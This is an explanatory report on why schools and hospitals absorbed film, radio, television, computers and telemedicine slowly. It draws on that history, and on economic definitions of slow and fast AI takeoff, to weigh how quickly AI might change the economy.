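# Why schools, hospitals and courts absorbed film, radio, television and computers slowly, and what that implies for the speed of AI's impact

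## The question and four possible explanations

In 1922 the inventor Thomas Edison told *McClure's* magazine that film would largely replace school textbooks within a few years (quoted in *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions*, 2025). In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), the education scholar Larry Cuban judged that the textbook and the chalkboard still served teachers far better than the machines did.

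People made similar forecasts when radio, television and computers followed film into schools. They also made them for television links between doctors, computerized patient records and cameras in courtrooms. These tools changed daily work late, in part, or hardly at all. The reasons now matter in practice because forecasts of how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy depend partly on whether the same obstacles will slow it.

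Economists often class AI, like electricity and computing, as a general-purpose technology, as Esposito and Zhang (2026) do in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, define these as technologies that many sectors use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the sectors using them. They put most weight on the further inventions. Manufacturers, for example, got the full benefit of the electric motor only when they redesigned their factories around it. Of film, radio, television and computers, only the computer plainly qualifies. Better film projectors did not set off a wave of invention in banking or farming, so the computer's record is a closer guide to AI than film's, which calls for more caution.

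### Access, use and changed practice

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time, and its measured speed depends on whether one counts access, use or changed practice. Access means that the tool is present, as when a school has a projector in a storeroom. Use means that people work with it regularly, as when a teacher shows a film every Friday. Changed practice means that they do the work itself differently because of the tool, as when a school plans its lessons, its timetable or its teachers' duties around film.

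Most published figures on AI measure use, and some of that use is light. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares surveys of American adults aged 18 to 64 and finds that AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet had by the same number of years after its introduction. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two.

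In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute what such comparisons prove. In August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Measured by hours, they suggest, AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer did. Computers were also expensive, while anyone could open a chatbot for little or nothing. The hours figure is more than two years old and is surely higher now, but a count of people who have tried a tool still doesn't show how much they use it.

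Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI as a whole in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organization RAND. They separate the dates when a capability first exists, when organizations deploy it, and when it measurably affects productivity or jobs. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may therefore both be right.

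### The S-shaped curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up, and level off as the remaining non-users run out. The simplest formula for this shape is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here F is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and t₀ is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the formula rearranges to ln[F/(1 − F)] = r(t − t₀). The ratio F/(1 − F) rises 81-fold, from 1/9 at 10 percent adoption to 9 at 90 percent, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r.

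At a growth rate of 0.1 a year, adoption takes 44 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, and at a rate of 0.5 it takes about 9. The slower curve adds 2.5 percentage points a year at its steepest, and the faster one adds 12.5. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg report that electric motors went from under 5 percent of American factory horsepower at the turn of the twentieth century to over 80 percent by 1930. That fits a rate of about 0.14, or roughly thirty years from 10 to 90 percent.

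Marketing researchers often use a slightly more general version, the Bass model, in which a non-user's chance of adopting in a given period is p + qF. Here p represents outside influences such as advertising, and q represents imitation of the share F who already use the product. Setting p to zero gives the logistic curve. *Toward a new AI winter* (2026), a paper on boom-and-bust cycles in technology, lists only a handful of studies that fit such models to AI. One found that AI adoption at a single American college ran 2.34 times faster than classical benchmarks, which is weak evidence about the whole economy.

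At low adoption, growth depends almost entirely on r, so forecasters can learn little about the ceiling from a fast start. Early on, a tool that will reach 20 percent of users looks much like one that will reach all of them. Explanations of slow adoption differ in whether the obstacles they describe lower the growth rate or the ceiling.

### Four explanations of slowness

One explanation is organizational inertia, the tendency of an organization to keep its routines, roles and schedules when a new tool would require changing them. Cuban contrasts elementary schools, where one or two teachers have the same children all day, with secondary schools, where a student has five to seven teachers in different subjects. An elementary teacher can rearrange the day around a new tool, but a secondary teacher needs colleagues to agree and the timetable to change.

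Another explanation is that organizations have not made the complementary investments in training, redesigned work, software and data that a tool needs before it brings benefits. Part of this investment is co-invention, the work of adapting a general tool to one organization's circumstances. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed why markets supply too little of it. When users invest in adapting a tool, they enlarge its maker's market, and when the maker improves the tool, the users gain. Neither side collects the benefit it gives the other, so both innovate "too little, too late" if they deal only through ordinary sales. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is not written down, so each organization may have to adapt the tool separately.

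The third possible explanation is regulation, meaning the laws, professional licensing, liability, payment rules and rules of procedure that decide who may use a tool and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. They also looked at about 50 cases in which statistical predictions, such as forecasts of crime or child maltreatment, were used to make decisions about individuals. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute largely to safety concerns. The finding would be equally consistent with newer methods being no better at predicting these outcomes.

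The remaining possibility is that the tools were not worth using. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sold a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that it did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Whether a tool is worth using also depends on its price. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg note that replacing mechanical parts with electronic circuits was often wasteful, because the circuits needed many more components to do the same job. It became worthwhile once each component cost almost nothing.

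These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Which tools should spread | Effect of a subsidy for the tool | Effect of a change of law | Effect of a far better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational inertia | Those that fit existing routines and roles | Access rises and use barely moves | Permission does little; an order or an emergency that breaks the routine raises use | Still slow, unless the tool needs less rearrangement or new organizations take over the work |
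| Missing complements | Those that need little training, data or redesign, and in large, rich organizations first | Small, unless the money also pays for training and redesign, and then only after some years | Small, unless the law brings funds or common standards | Faster, because the side investments pay back more, and faster again if the tool does some of the preparation |
| Regulation | Those that need nobody's permission or reimbursement | Small while the rule stands | A jump soon afterwards, only in the places that changed the law | A wait for the rule to change, with growing pressure to change it |
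| Little value | Those with a clear benefit to the person using them, quickly and without help | Use rises until the money runs out, with no better results | None; the permission goes unused | Rapid spread, whatever happened to earlier tools |

Equipment that sits idle after a subsidy could be explained by inertia, missing complements or little value. Funding training and redesign is a better test, because it should increase use if complements were missing and do little if the organization simply would not change. Similarly, repealing a restriction should increase use if regulation was the obstacle and do little if the tool had little value. The obstacles can also reinforce one another. A restrictive rule may survive for decades because nobody finds the forbidden tool useful enough to fight for.

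Disagreement about AI is mostly about the last column. Sarma and colleagues describe a "rapid diffusion" position on which very capable systems would adapt themselves to an organization, remove obstacles to their own deployment and learn on the job. In other words, AI would supply its own complements. This argument is weaker for licensing and liability, where its proponents rely on commercial and geopolitical competition to force the pace. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect organizations and laws to set the speed whatever the tool can do, and they expect the change to take decades.

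### What "fast takeoff" means

This report defines the speed of AI takeoff by economic output, which statisticians can measure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by the time between human-level and far superhuman AI, and counted minutes to days as fast. That transition could happen inside a laboratory without affecting the economy for a while. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world output instead. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* defines takeoff as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first year in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast, in the sense used here, if output doubles in about a year with no such four-year doubling beforehand.

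Output that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100 percent. Another version of Christiano's test uses an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, which correspond to annual growth of about 9 and 41 percent. The world economy has recently grown roughly 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years, so even the "slow" takeoff would be far faster than world growth in modern times.

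AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for fast growth, meaning a doubling in n years with no earlier doubling in 4n years or less. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years, and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around when farming began. Both cases depend on very rough reconstructions of ancient economies.

### Why the history bears on the forecast

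Sectors that don't grow make it harder for world output to double. If a fifth of output could not grow in a given year, the rest would have to grow by 125 percent for the total to double at constant prices. Schools, hospitals and courts, and the work around them, make up a good part of a rich economy, so how long they take to absorb a useful tool affects whether world output could double in a year.

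Institutions that resist weaker AI could postpone a takeoff but make it more abrupt. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* (undated), an online essay, describes a scenario in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is almost powerful enough to transform it. Output then jumps without first doubling over four years, which counts as a fast takeoff on Christiano's test. The older technologies are a better guide to the delay than to the jump, since none of them came near to doubling world output in four years.

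Schools, hospitals and courts are also hard places to introduce new technology, so evidence from them probably understates how fast AI could spread elsewhere. Governments fund or regulate all of them, so a school that ignores a better tool rarely closes, and one that adopts it may not keep the savings. Professionals run the daily work and protect their control over it, though some professions have more power to do this than others. Cuban remarks that a hospital administrator who ordered surgeons to use a new machine would seem out of line, yet school officials did much the same to teachers.

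The results of schools, hospitals and courts are also hard to measure, so it is difficult to show that a tool is worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two kinds of legal work. Sorting requests by area of law has right answers that anyone can check. Automating court filings would change the profession far more, but preparing one involves strategy on which good lawyers differ.

Private industry can also change when new firms replace old ones, which mostly doesn't happen with schools, hospitals and courts. A new hospital needs licenses and a great deal of capital, and nobody can open a competing county court. Esposito and Zhang found that between 1982 and 1998, as computing spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost jobs on net. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of payroll employment. These data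 do not show which firms used computers well, but they suggest how an economy can change even when its older organizations do not.

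## Film, radio, television and computers in schools

Researchers began counting the machines in American schools in the early 1920s, and later asked teachers and principals why they used them so little. Their surveys recorded access far better than use, and hardly anyone measured whether teaching changed.

### Film

Edison had been forecasting the end of the schoolbook for about ten years before his 1922 interview, and for part of that time he had films and projectors to sell. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* collects the earlier forecasts. In 1911 he proposed renting schools a set of films for eight dollars a week, and remarked that this sum wouldn't hire much of a teacher. By 1912 he had listed about 4,000 subjects to film and was planning an eight-year course. In July 1913 he declared that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and predicted that the change would happen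 within ten years. In 1925 he complained that educators had failed to respond, then predicted that textbooks would be gone in another ten years.

Edison's forecast that films would replace textbooks embarrassed some film enthusiasts. In 1922 *The Educational Screen*, a magazine for people who taught with pictures and films, called the idea a "pompous absurdity". The film historian Gaycken, in *Learning with the Lights Off* (2012), describes it as an exaggerated version of a milder forecast, though interviews show that Edison partly exaggerated it himself. Jamison, who had worked with Edison on motion pictures, recalled in *Edison Tried It, Too* (1943) that people twisted the forecast into one about replacing teachers. Many teachers took offence and dismissed Edison's practical ideas along with it.

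Few schools could have shown his films in any case. The Educational Screen reported on a survey of 5,000 schools in 1922. Of the 1,592 that answered, 161, or about one in ten, had a film projector. Schools without equipment had less reason to answer, so the true share was probably lower. If none of the schools that didn't answer had a projector, it was about 3 percent.

The US Office of Education launched a national survey of schools' visual equipment in January 1936, with a grant from the American Council on Education. About 9,000 school systems replied, covering 95 percent of cities with 5,000 people or more and a smaller share of rural districts, according to the director's summary, *The Use of Visual Equipment in Elementary and Secondary Schools* (1937). *Futures That Never Happened* (Tyack and Hansot, 1985) cites what appears to be the same survey, which counted about 6,000 silent projectors,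 450 sound projectors and 11,000 radios in 21,000 districts but did not establish how many worked. If these totals cover only the systems that replied, the national totals were somewhat higher.

TIME's *Education* (1937) blamed a vicious circle for the slow spread of film in schools. Only 10,000 of the country's 300,000 schoolhouses had a projector for 16 mm film, the cheaper gauge that schools used, so most Hollywood producers saw no profit in making films for them. Most of the educational films on offer were dull, amateurish or out of date, so schools had little reason to buy projectors. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described this problem, in which each side waits for the other to invest, for general-purpose technologies. To break the circle, Hollywood's trade association spent $50,000 on a search of its members' films for anything teachers could use, and the Rockefellers' General Education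 Board gave $75,000 to test a series of film excerpts in classrooms.

Within a few years schools had much better access. A 1941 Commerce Department survey, funded by fifteen film distributors and projector makers, found 14,890 projectors in about 17,500 high schools and colleges. *The audio-visual handbook* (1942) inferred that most of these institutions had one, although some must have owned several. It also judged that good sound films, whose scarcity had been one of the main obstacles to buying, were now plentiful enough for an average school.

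A lack of projectors and films was not the only obstacle to regular use. *Techno-Reformers and Classroom Teachers* (Cuban, 1996) reports that by the 1950s a few teachers were serious users of film and radio, but a large majority did not use them. Cuban's *Teachers and Machines* gives the reasons that recurred in studies of film: teachers did not know how to run the equipment, films and projectors cost too much to buy and maintain, the projector was not there when they needed it, and finding a film that suited the class took work. These reasons concern the difficulty of using film and do not show whether pupils learned more from it.

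### Radio

Benjamin Darrow, an energetic promoter of radio in schools, founded the Ohio School of the Air, which broadcast lessons to classrooms. In *Radio The Assistant Teacher*, Darrow (1932) credits the politician Gifford Pinchot with the first money and the Payne Fund, a private foundation, with continuing it. A commercial station gave free airtime, and the Ohio legislature contributed. In the book's introduction, an editor at the National Education Association predicted that radio and television would become as common in schools as books, and estimated that even a 5 percent gain in effectiveness would be worth $100 million a year.

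Darrow openly reported the early failures. In 1922 New Jersey pupils built scores of radio receivers in their shop and science classes, but hardly any broadcasts suited a lesson, and tuning in caused too much confusion to do often. In Oakland, California, most teachers rated the broadcast lessons of 1924 to 1926 very successful, but the broadcasts ended when their promoter took a job in another city. Colleges and universities had 105 radio stations at the peak and fewer than half as many by 1932.

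Cuban's *Teachers and Machines* reports that when researchers asked almost 2,000 Ohio principals in 1941 why their classrooms made so little use of radio, half answered that they had no receiver. Nearly a quarter named timetable difficulties, and fewer than one in ten said that their teachers were not interested. A principal might prefer to blame a missing receiver, but access was clearly a real obstacle at that date. Two years later, a six-year study sponsored by the Federal Communications Commission and supported by a foundation concluded that schools had not accepted radio as a "full-fledged member of the educational family". Cuban notes that the same study found radio spreading rapidly in homes, so its price and quality cannot have made it useless in general.

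By the late 1950s more schools had the equipment. Adkins (1959), in *A study of certain factors that influence the use of radio broadcasts*, sent postcards to 2,240 Texas teachers of grades one to nine, and 58.6 percent replied. Of those who replied, 82 percent could use a radio, a tape recorder or another player in class, and 49 percent had both a radio and a tape recorder. Adkins warned that teachers who had equipment or were keen on audio were more likely to return the card, so the figures are too high for Texas as a whole.

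About three quarters of the difficulties the same teachers reported with broadcasts came from the medium and how they had to use it, and a quarter from the content of the programs. More of them wanted the programs on tape than in any other form. Adkins concluded that better scheduling by the stations would not persuade many of them to use broadcasts. A teacher can play a tape when the class is ready and stop or replay it, whereas a broadcast at ten o'clock is useless to a class that has arithmetic at ten.

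### Television

Television had much more funding. Federal regulators licensed educational stations from the early 1950s, and the Ford Foundation and its Fund for the Advancement of Education paid for television's first use in schools and colleges. Cuban recounts that rising enrollments had left schools badly short of teachers, and television seemed a way for good teachers to reach more students. He writes that "Television was hurled at teachers." People outside the classroom planned the whole effort, and the teacher's role was close to a technician's.

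The Ford Foundation's best-known project was in Hagerstown, Maryland. From 1956, the surrounding county used Ford money and equipment from manufacturers to send lessons by cable from a studio to its schools. A studio teacher presented new material, and the classroom teacher prepared the pupils and followed up afterwards. The county kept paying after the grant ended, which suggests that it valued the service, but televised lessons took up only a minority of the school day.

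American Samoa, a US territory in the Pacific, went further in 1964, when its government used federal money to make televised lessons the core of instruction. It judged that too few local teachers had the training or the English to teach a modern curriculum. By the 1970s the teachers had more training, and many, especially in the high schools, wanted to run their own lessons. Officials gave them more choice, viewing fell, and television became a supplement. The government's order had put television in every school and kept it in use for several years, but it had not made teachers want it. Television may also have lost much of its advantage as the teachers improved.

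Most American districts never approached the scale of either project. Tyack and Hansot cite a 1961 count that found an average of 1.65 television sets per district, after a decade of enthusiastic articles and well-publicized experiments.

In a Michigan study, some teachers approved of television in schools but did not want it in their own classrooms. Gork (1961), in *A Comparative Study of Selected Elementary School Teachers' and Administrators' Attitudes*, surveyed 189 teachers and a group of administrators in September 1959 and again in June 1960, before and after a year of half-hour lessons broadcast by a university station. The teachers were very favorable at first and somewhat less so by the end. In June 1960, nearly 90 percent of respondents wanted television to expand in the nation's schools, but only 67 percent wanted to continue it in their own classrooms.

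Few teachers worried that pupils would look up to the television teacher instead of them, and few minded that pupils could not ask questions during the broadcasts. Teachers complained most about the extra time and effort television took and about having to follow a course of study chosen elsewhere. Administrators, who did not have to teach around the broadcasts, favored television more than teachers did. Gork, the principal of a school in the project, found that administrators short of teachers had sometimes imposed television in a hurry, but that this was not the general rule.

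Teachers continued to share a small set of complaints. Cuban reports that when researchers asked West Virginia teachers in 1977–78 why they did not use video lessons more, four reasons accounted for more than three quarters of their answers.

### Computers

Schools acquired desktop computers faster than any of the earlier machines. *Computers Meet Classroom; Classroom Wins* (Cuban, 1992) reports that 18 percent of American schools had computers in 1981 and 98 percent had them in 1991. If adoption followed a logistic curve, its growth rate was about 0.54 a year, and it took roughly eight years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Over the same decade the number of students per computer fell from 125 to 18.

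Computer use in schools stayed low. Students who used computers at all did so for a little more than an hour a week, about 4 percent of teaching time, and by 1996 Cuban put the share at about 5 percent. Schools taught computing as a subject, like typing, or used computers for worksheet-style exercises. Tyack and Hansot had found in early surveys that about two thirds of high-school computer time went to courses in programming or computer literacy. In elementary schools, 40 percent went to drills.

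School boards and administrators bought the machines under pressure from business leaders and public officials, usually without asking teachers. The promoters' forecasts were as bold as Edison's. In 1984 Seymour Papert, who helped create the children's programming language Logo, said that the computer would "blow up the school". He meant school as an institution with classes, exams and pupils grouped by age.

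*Findings from the Teaching, Learning, and Computing Survey* (Becker, 2000) reports which teachers used computers in class, based on a 1998 national survey of more than 4,000 teachers, including a nationally representative sample of 2,251 who taught grades 4 to 12. Becker counted teachers as frequent users if a typical student had used a computer in their class more than 20 times in about 30 weeks. By that measure, 24 percent of secondary English teachers were frequent users, compared with one in six science teachers, one in eight social studies teachers and one in nine mathematics teachers. About two fifths of elementary teachers who taught one class all day were frequent users.

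For *Oversold and Underused* (2001), Cuban then studied schools in Silicon Valley, from preschools to a university, where a lack of computers or enthusiasm could least explain low use. In the two high schools he observed, fewer than one teacher in ten used computers in class at least once a week, and more than half did not use them at all. Many of the same teachers prepared lessons on a computer at home. He predicted that computers would not fundamentally change teaching.

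### Cuban's explanation

Cuban traces all four histories to the way a school organizes its work. A typical American school sorts children by age and puts 25 to 35 of them in a room with one teacher. In secondary schools, each class usually lasts less than an hour. The teacher must keep order, because nobody learns much without it, but must also cover a set amount of material, test the pupils on it, get to know each of them and teach them to behave as the community expects. These duties conflict with one another.

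Teachers settled into the habits of talking to the whole class, asking questions, going through the textbook and setting written work. In *Teachers and Machines*, Cuban points out that some of these habits were once reforms. Teaching the whole class at once was a nineteenth-century way to handle the variety of pupils in a room, and worksheets gave most of the class something to do while the teacher helped a few.

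People outside the classroom choose the machines, usually hoping to get more learning from each hour of teaching. Administrators decide whether to buy them, but teachers decide whether to use them, because no administrator is in the room. According to Cuban, teachers want to know whether they can learn to use a machine quickly, whether it will serve in more than one situation, whether it breaks down and who repairs it, whether pupils will gain enough to justify the effort, and whether it will disrupt the class or weaken the teacher's authority. If a machine does badly on these questions, teachers use it occasionally or not at all.

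Promoters promise that a new technology will transform schools, researchers find that schools use it little or unimaginatively, and critics blame the teachers until another invention revives the hope. Tyack and Hansot found traces of this cycle in an index of education journals covering fifty years. Articles on radio, film, television and programmed instruction, which led pupils through a subject in small tested steps, each rose and fell in waves of four to eight years.

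This explanation describes a form of organizational inertia in which the routine persists because it solves a hard problem. A teacher who replaces the routine with a machine still has that problem. Cuban therefore doubts the usual remedies of better machines, technical help and training. A survey of 750 university professors reported in Education Week (1997) gives him some support. Fifty-nine percent never used a computer in class even though help was available, and between 70 and 90 percent had not visited any of the five campus centers that offered advice.

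But the professors are also a problem for Cuban's argument. They rarely have to keep order and they choose their own course content, yet most of them did no better than schoolteachers. Two thirds said that lack of time to develop course software was a strong factor. This missing complement would slow a teacher in any kind of institution.

### What did spread

Schools have adopted many tools. Tyack and Hansot list the blackboard, cheap paper in place of slates, a book for each child, globes and maps, steel pens and then ballpoints, and, after some controversy, the pocket calculator. In 1841 an admirer of the blackboard ranked whoever introduced it among the best contributors to learning, if not among the greatest benefactors of mankind. Cuban adds the mimeograph, a hand-cranked copier that let teachers make their own worksheets, and later the photocopier and the overhead projector. Advertisements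 for the projector promised that teachers could sit facing the class with their notes at hand.

School administrators adopted new technology faster than teachers did. Electric bells, telephones, loudspeakers and school buses were common by the end of the 1920s, and software for payroll, purchasing and timetables arrived with the computer. Administrators could adopt these without changing any teacher's lessons.

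Schools did change. Teachers adopted some tools, mostly those that did an existing job with less effort, and their teaching methods changed too. Cuban found that in the 1890s teachers almost always taught the whole class together, while a century later elementary teachers mixed whole-class, small-group and individual work. This large change took several generations.

Explaining adoption by "fit" can become circular, since one can always say afterwards that a tool that spread must have fitted. A better check is to compare two ways of delivering much the same material, only one of which lets the teacher choose the timing. The Texas teachers preferred tapes to live radio. Cuban counts the videocassette player among the machines most teachers came to use, and broadcast television among those most did not. Becker found that secondary teachers of academic subjects with five to eight computers in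 their own classroom were twice as likely to be frequent users as those who took their classes to a shared room with at least fifteen. Teachers had to book the shared room weeks ahead.

None of these comparisons is controlled. Teachers who wanted computers may have been the ones who got them, and the videocassette came decades after television, when sets were cheap and common. Cuban is also inconsistent, since he wrote in 1992 that teachers used videocassettes sparingly. But the comparisons, like the complaints about timetables in Ohio and inflexible courses in Michigan, suggest that teachers objected less to recorded sound and pictures than to losing control of class time.

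### Whether the machines taught any better

Perhaps the machines were not good enough to be worth the trouble. The best early evidence comes from television. Researchers compared the standardized test scores of pupils who had televised lessons with those of pupils who had ordinary ones. Cuban summarizes the findings as no substantial difference. Gork cites a 1959 report from the Ford Foundation and its Fund that also found most of the comparisons statistically insignificant, even though the foundation had every reason to publish a gain.

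Schools tried television during a teacher shortage to save teachers' time, which would have made it valuable even if it taught only as well as a person. But it saved no time, because an adult still had to sit with the children, and Gork's teachers reported that television added to their work. To save labor, a school would have had to put far more pupils in front of each screen or employ fewer teachers, and parents also rely on schools to look after children during the day. Television was worth little to schools as they were organized but might have been worth more to a school built around it, so it is hard to separate its low value from organizational inertia as reasons for its slow adoption.

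The education writer Lemov concludes that teachers probably applied new technology rationally and that the pundits were wrong about it. Cuban and Jandrić (2015), in *The dubious promise of educational technologies*, make a related criticism of theories of how innovations spread. Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard account, called late adopters "laggards", which assumes that the innovation deserves adopting, when a teacher may have good reasons to refuse it.

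Researchers later argued about whether some media teach better than others. In 1983 the educational psychologist Richard Clark reviewed decades of comparisons and concluded that media deliver instruction without affecting how much students learn, much as a truck delivers groceries without improving anyone's diet. His main argument was that studies finding a gain from computers had usually also changed the teaching method, the content or the effort put into preparing lessons, so the computer may not have caused the gain. In one set of college studies, the computer's advantage was about half a standard deviation when different people had prepared the computer lessons and the ordinary ones, but little more than a tenth when the same teacher had prepared both. Clark also suspected that some gains came from novelty and would fade.

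Robert Kozma replied in the early 1990s that Clark had drawn too sharp a line between medium and method, because some methods depend on what a medium can do. A computer, unlike a printed page, can simulate objects moving without friction and let pupils push them about. Kozma thought researchers should ask which features of a medium help which learners with which tasks. Clark answered with a test of replaceability. If another medium could produce the same learning, he argued, then the original medium was not the cause, and schools should buy the cheapest one that works.

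Clark and his critics disagree partly about what counts as a cause of learning, but Clark allowed that media can change the cost and speed of instruction. Schools have always known that a patient tutor for each child works well, but they could not afford it. Film and television could not provide such tutoring because they gave every pupil the same lesson at the same pace. If software can provide it cheaply, its value lies in the lower cost, and Clark's argument gives no reason to doubt that value.

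Up to the late 1990s, the evidence that computers improved learning was thin. In *Computers Make Kids Smarter—Right?*, Kirkpatrick and Cuban (1998) reviewed the research that advocates often cited and did not accept the advocates' conclusion. Later randomized trials test the question better than any study available then.

### Critics, and a forecast that failed

Becker's survey directly tested Cuban's argument. Becker concluded that Cuban was right that few teachers used computers often, but wrong that the conditions of teaching made this inevitable. Cuban had argued that poor technical skills were not holding teachers back, but Becker found that teachers in the top quarter for computer knowledge had their students use about three times as many types of software as teachers in the bottom quarter.

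The timetable also mattered modestly, and the curriculum mattered more. Where classes ran for 90 to 120 minutes, 19 percent of secondary academic teachers were frequent users, against 15 percent in schools with ordinary periods. Among teachers who covered a few topics in depth, 29 percent were frequent users, against 14 percent of those who covered many, but only one in thirteen teachers taught a few topics in depth.

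Teachers were most likely to use computers when several conditions were met at once. Becker found that more than three quarters of academic teachers had their students use word processors regularly in class if the teachers had at least five computers in the room, at least average technical skill, and a strong belief that students should work things out for themselves. This does not show that supplying computers and training would lead other teachers to do the same, because these teachers already held those beliefs. Becker also found some evidence that using computers helped teachers put such beliefs into practice, mainly where the school or an outside reform program heavily emphasized computers.

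In 1986 Cuban predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10 percent of weekly teaching time in elementary schools, or more than 5 percent in secondary schools. In the 2015 interview with Jandrić he admitted that the forecast had "flat-lined". He guessed that by then over 30 percent of teachers used digital devices in lessons at least weekly and another 30 to 40 percent at least monthly. These figures do not strictly refute the forecast, because they count teachers and the forecast was about the share of teaching time.

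He had judged the computer of 1986 by the questions teachers ask, and the answers changed as computers improved. Becker notes that a teacher in the mid-1980s had to keep track of programs and pupils' files on dozens of floppy disks, and hard disks and networks later removed most of that labor. Computers also became cheap enough that schools could stop rationing them. A forecaster who knows that an organization rejects a tool still has to guess how much the tool will improve, and any forecast about AI based on this history has the same uncertainty.

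Cuban's prediction about how teachers would use computers held up better. He had expected them to fit computers into familiar lessons in ways that reformers would find unimaginative, and by 2015 he thought they had. In the interview *Being Skeptical of Technology*, he recalls that for his 2018 book he watched more than 40 Silicon Valley teachers who had mastered the technology so well that it receded into the background of the lesson. He had picked them for their skill, so they show what is possible rather than what is usual. He also forecast in the interview that in about 2040 well over 90 percent of American schools would still occupy buildings and group children by age, and at least three quarters of teachers would regularly use a device for part of a lesson.

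In *Few Americans Question Use of Computers in Classroom Lessons*, written in late 2025, Cuban says that every teacher and student now has a device at home or at school, and that using one in a lesson is as normal as reciting the Pledge of Allegiance. He adds that whether the devices help or hinder learning remains largely unknown. Skeptics had long said that schools would not use computers until vendors proved the machines' worth, but schools now use them routinely without that proof.

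People who work in Cuban's tradition disagree with those who think AI has broken the pattern. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026), a *New York Times* article that Cuban's blog carried in January 2026, describes Microsoft's plan to supply AI tools to more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates, and an agreement to provide a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan. These are top-down purchases of the kind Cuban has described since 1986. *What a Guide to AI in Schools Reveals (and What It Can't)* (Mishra, 2026) begins with a guidebook based on more than 120 interviews with American teachers and students. Citing Cuban, Mishra remarks that most AI use in schools is still conventional.

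Horn, who also writes about the future of schooling, argued in 2026 that the old story of slow adoption is now backward, because for the first time in his memory schools and teachers are adopting the newest technology aggressively. He and Mishra could both be right, because they are describing different stages. Teachers eventually adopted the laptop too, but pupils still move through school by age, one class period at a time.

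## Television links and computer records in hospitals

Schools used television to send one lesson to many classrooms, while a few American hospitals used it to connect a patient with a distant doctor. The hospital links worked, yet nearly all had closed by the early 1980s. Computerized patient records also worked in a few places early on, but took about forty years to reach most hospitals.

### Medicine by television

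In 1959 the Nebraska Psychiatric Institute in Omaha began using a television link to the university's anatomy department across the street. A neurologist examined a patient over the link, and a psychiatrist led group therapy. A federal grant then paid for a microwave link, opened in 1964, to the state mental hospital in Norfolk, 112 miles away. According to *When Television Was a Medical Device* (Humanities, 2017), Norfolk had three psychiatrists for 27 wards and no neurologist, so difficult cases had waited for a specialist to visit from Omaha. The new link let a neurologist in Omaha watch an examination live and let psychiatrists there hold regular rounds on every ward.

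The number of patients living at Norfolk fell from more than 900 in 1965 to 476 at the end of 1968. The Nebraska team attributed the drop partly to television and partly to new drugs and therapies. State mental hospitals across the country were losing patients in those years, so nobody can say how much the link contributed.

The second well-known television link began with a plane crash in October 1960, when an airliner leaving Boston's Logan Airport hit a flock of starlings and fell into the harbor. Some survivors died because sightseers' cars blocked the ambulances. Massachusetts General Hospital, less than three miles away, later helped open a clinic at the airport. Nurses staffed it around the clock, but doctors were there only for the four busiest hours of the day. Kenneth Bird, who ran the clinic, could not judge an elderly woman's injured hip from a nurse's telephone report and had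 to send her to the hospital by ambulance.

Bird's television link opened in April 1968, with cameras that could also transmit X-rays and magnified blood smears. Glyman (2023), in *How Traffic and Tragedy Combined to Launch Telemedicine at Massachusetts General Hospital*, reports that a doctor at the airport also saw the first 200 patients in person and said in 96 percent of cases that the findings would be similar. This is one doctor's opinion, and the patients were airport workers and travelers, but it suggests that television was good enough for everyday complaints when a nurse was in the room to help.

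### Why the links stayed few

By 1974, federal agencies were supporting 11 demonstration projects, from Harlem to northern Alaska. Humanities describes all of them as technical successes, but they all closed when the federal money stopped. Only one formal North American program begun before 1986 lasted into the mid-1990s, according to a review cited in the Institute of Medicine's *Telemedicine* (1996).

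Cost was the most immediate problem. The National Academies list few patients, a high cost per patient, unsatisfactory equipment and little planning for how to continue after the grant. The surviving program, at Memorial University of Newfoundland, began in 1977 with a three-month trial of one-way television. The trial succeeded, but the staff concluded that videotapes, printed material and the telephones doctors already had could do much of the same work for less. They continued the program mostly without video.

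Insurers' payment rules also slowed the use of television links. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, generally paid for a consultation only if doctor and patient met face to face, and private insurers tended to follow its policy. The Institute of Medicine reports that insurers feared a rise in consultations, some of them unnecessary, and that there was little evidence of benefit for most uses. Insurers therefore refused to pay partly because the benefits were unproven, but their refusal also made better evidence harder to get, because few doctors would regularly offer a service that nobody paid for.

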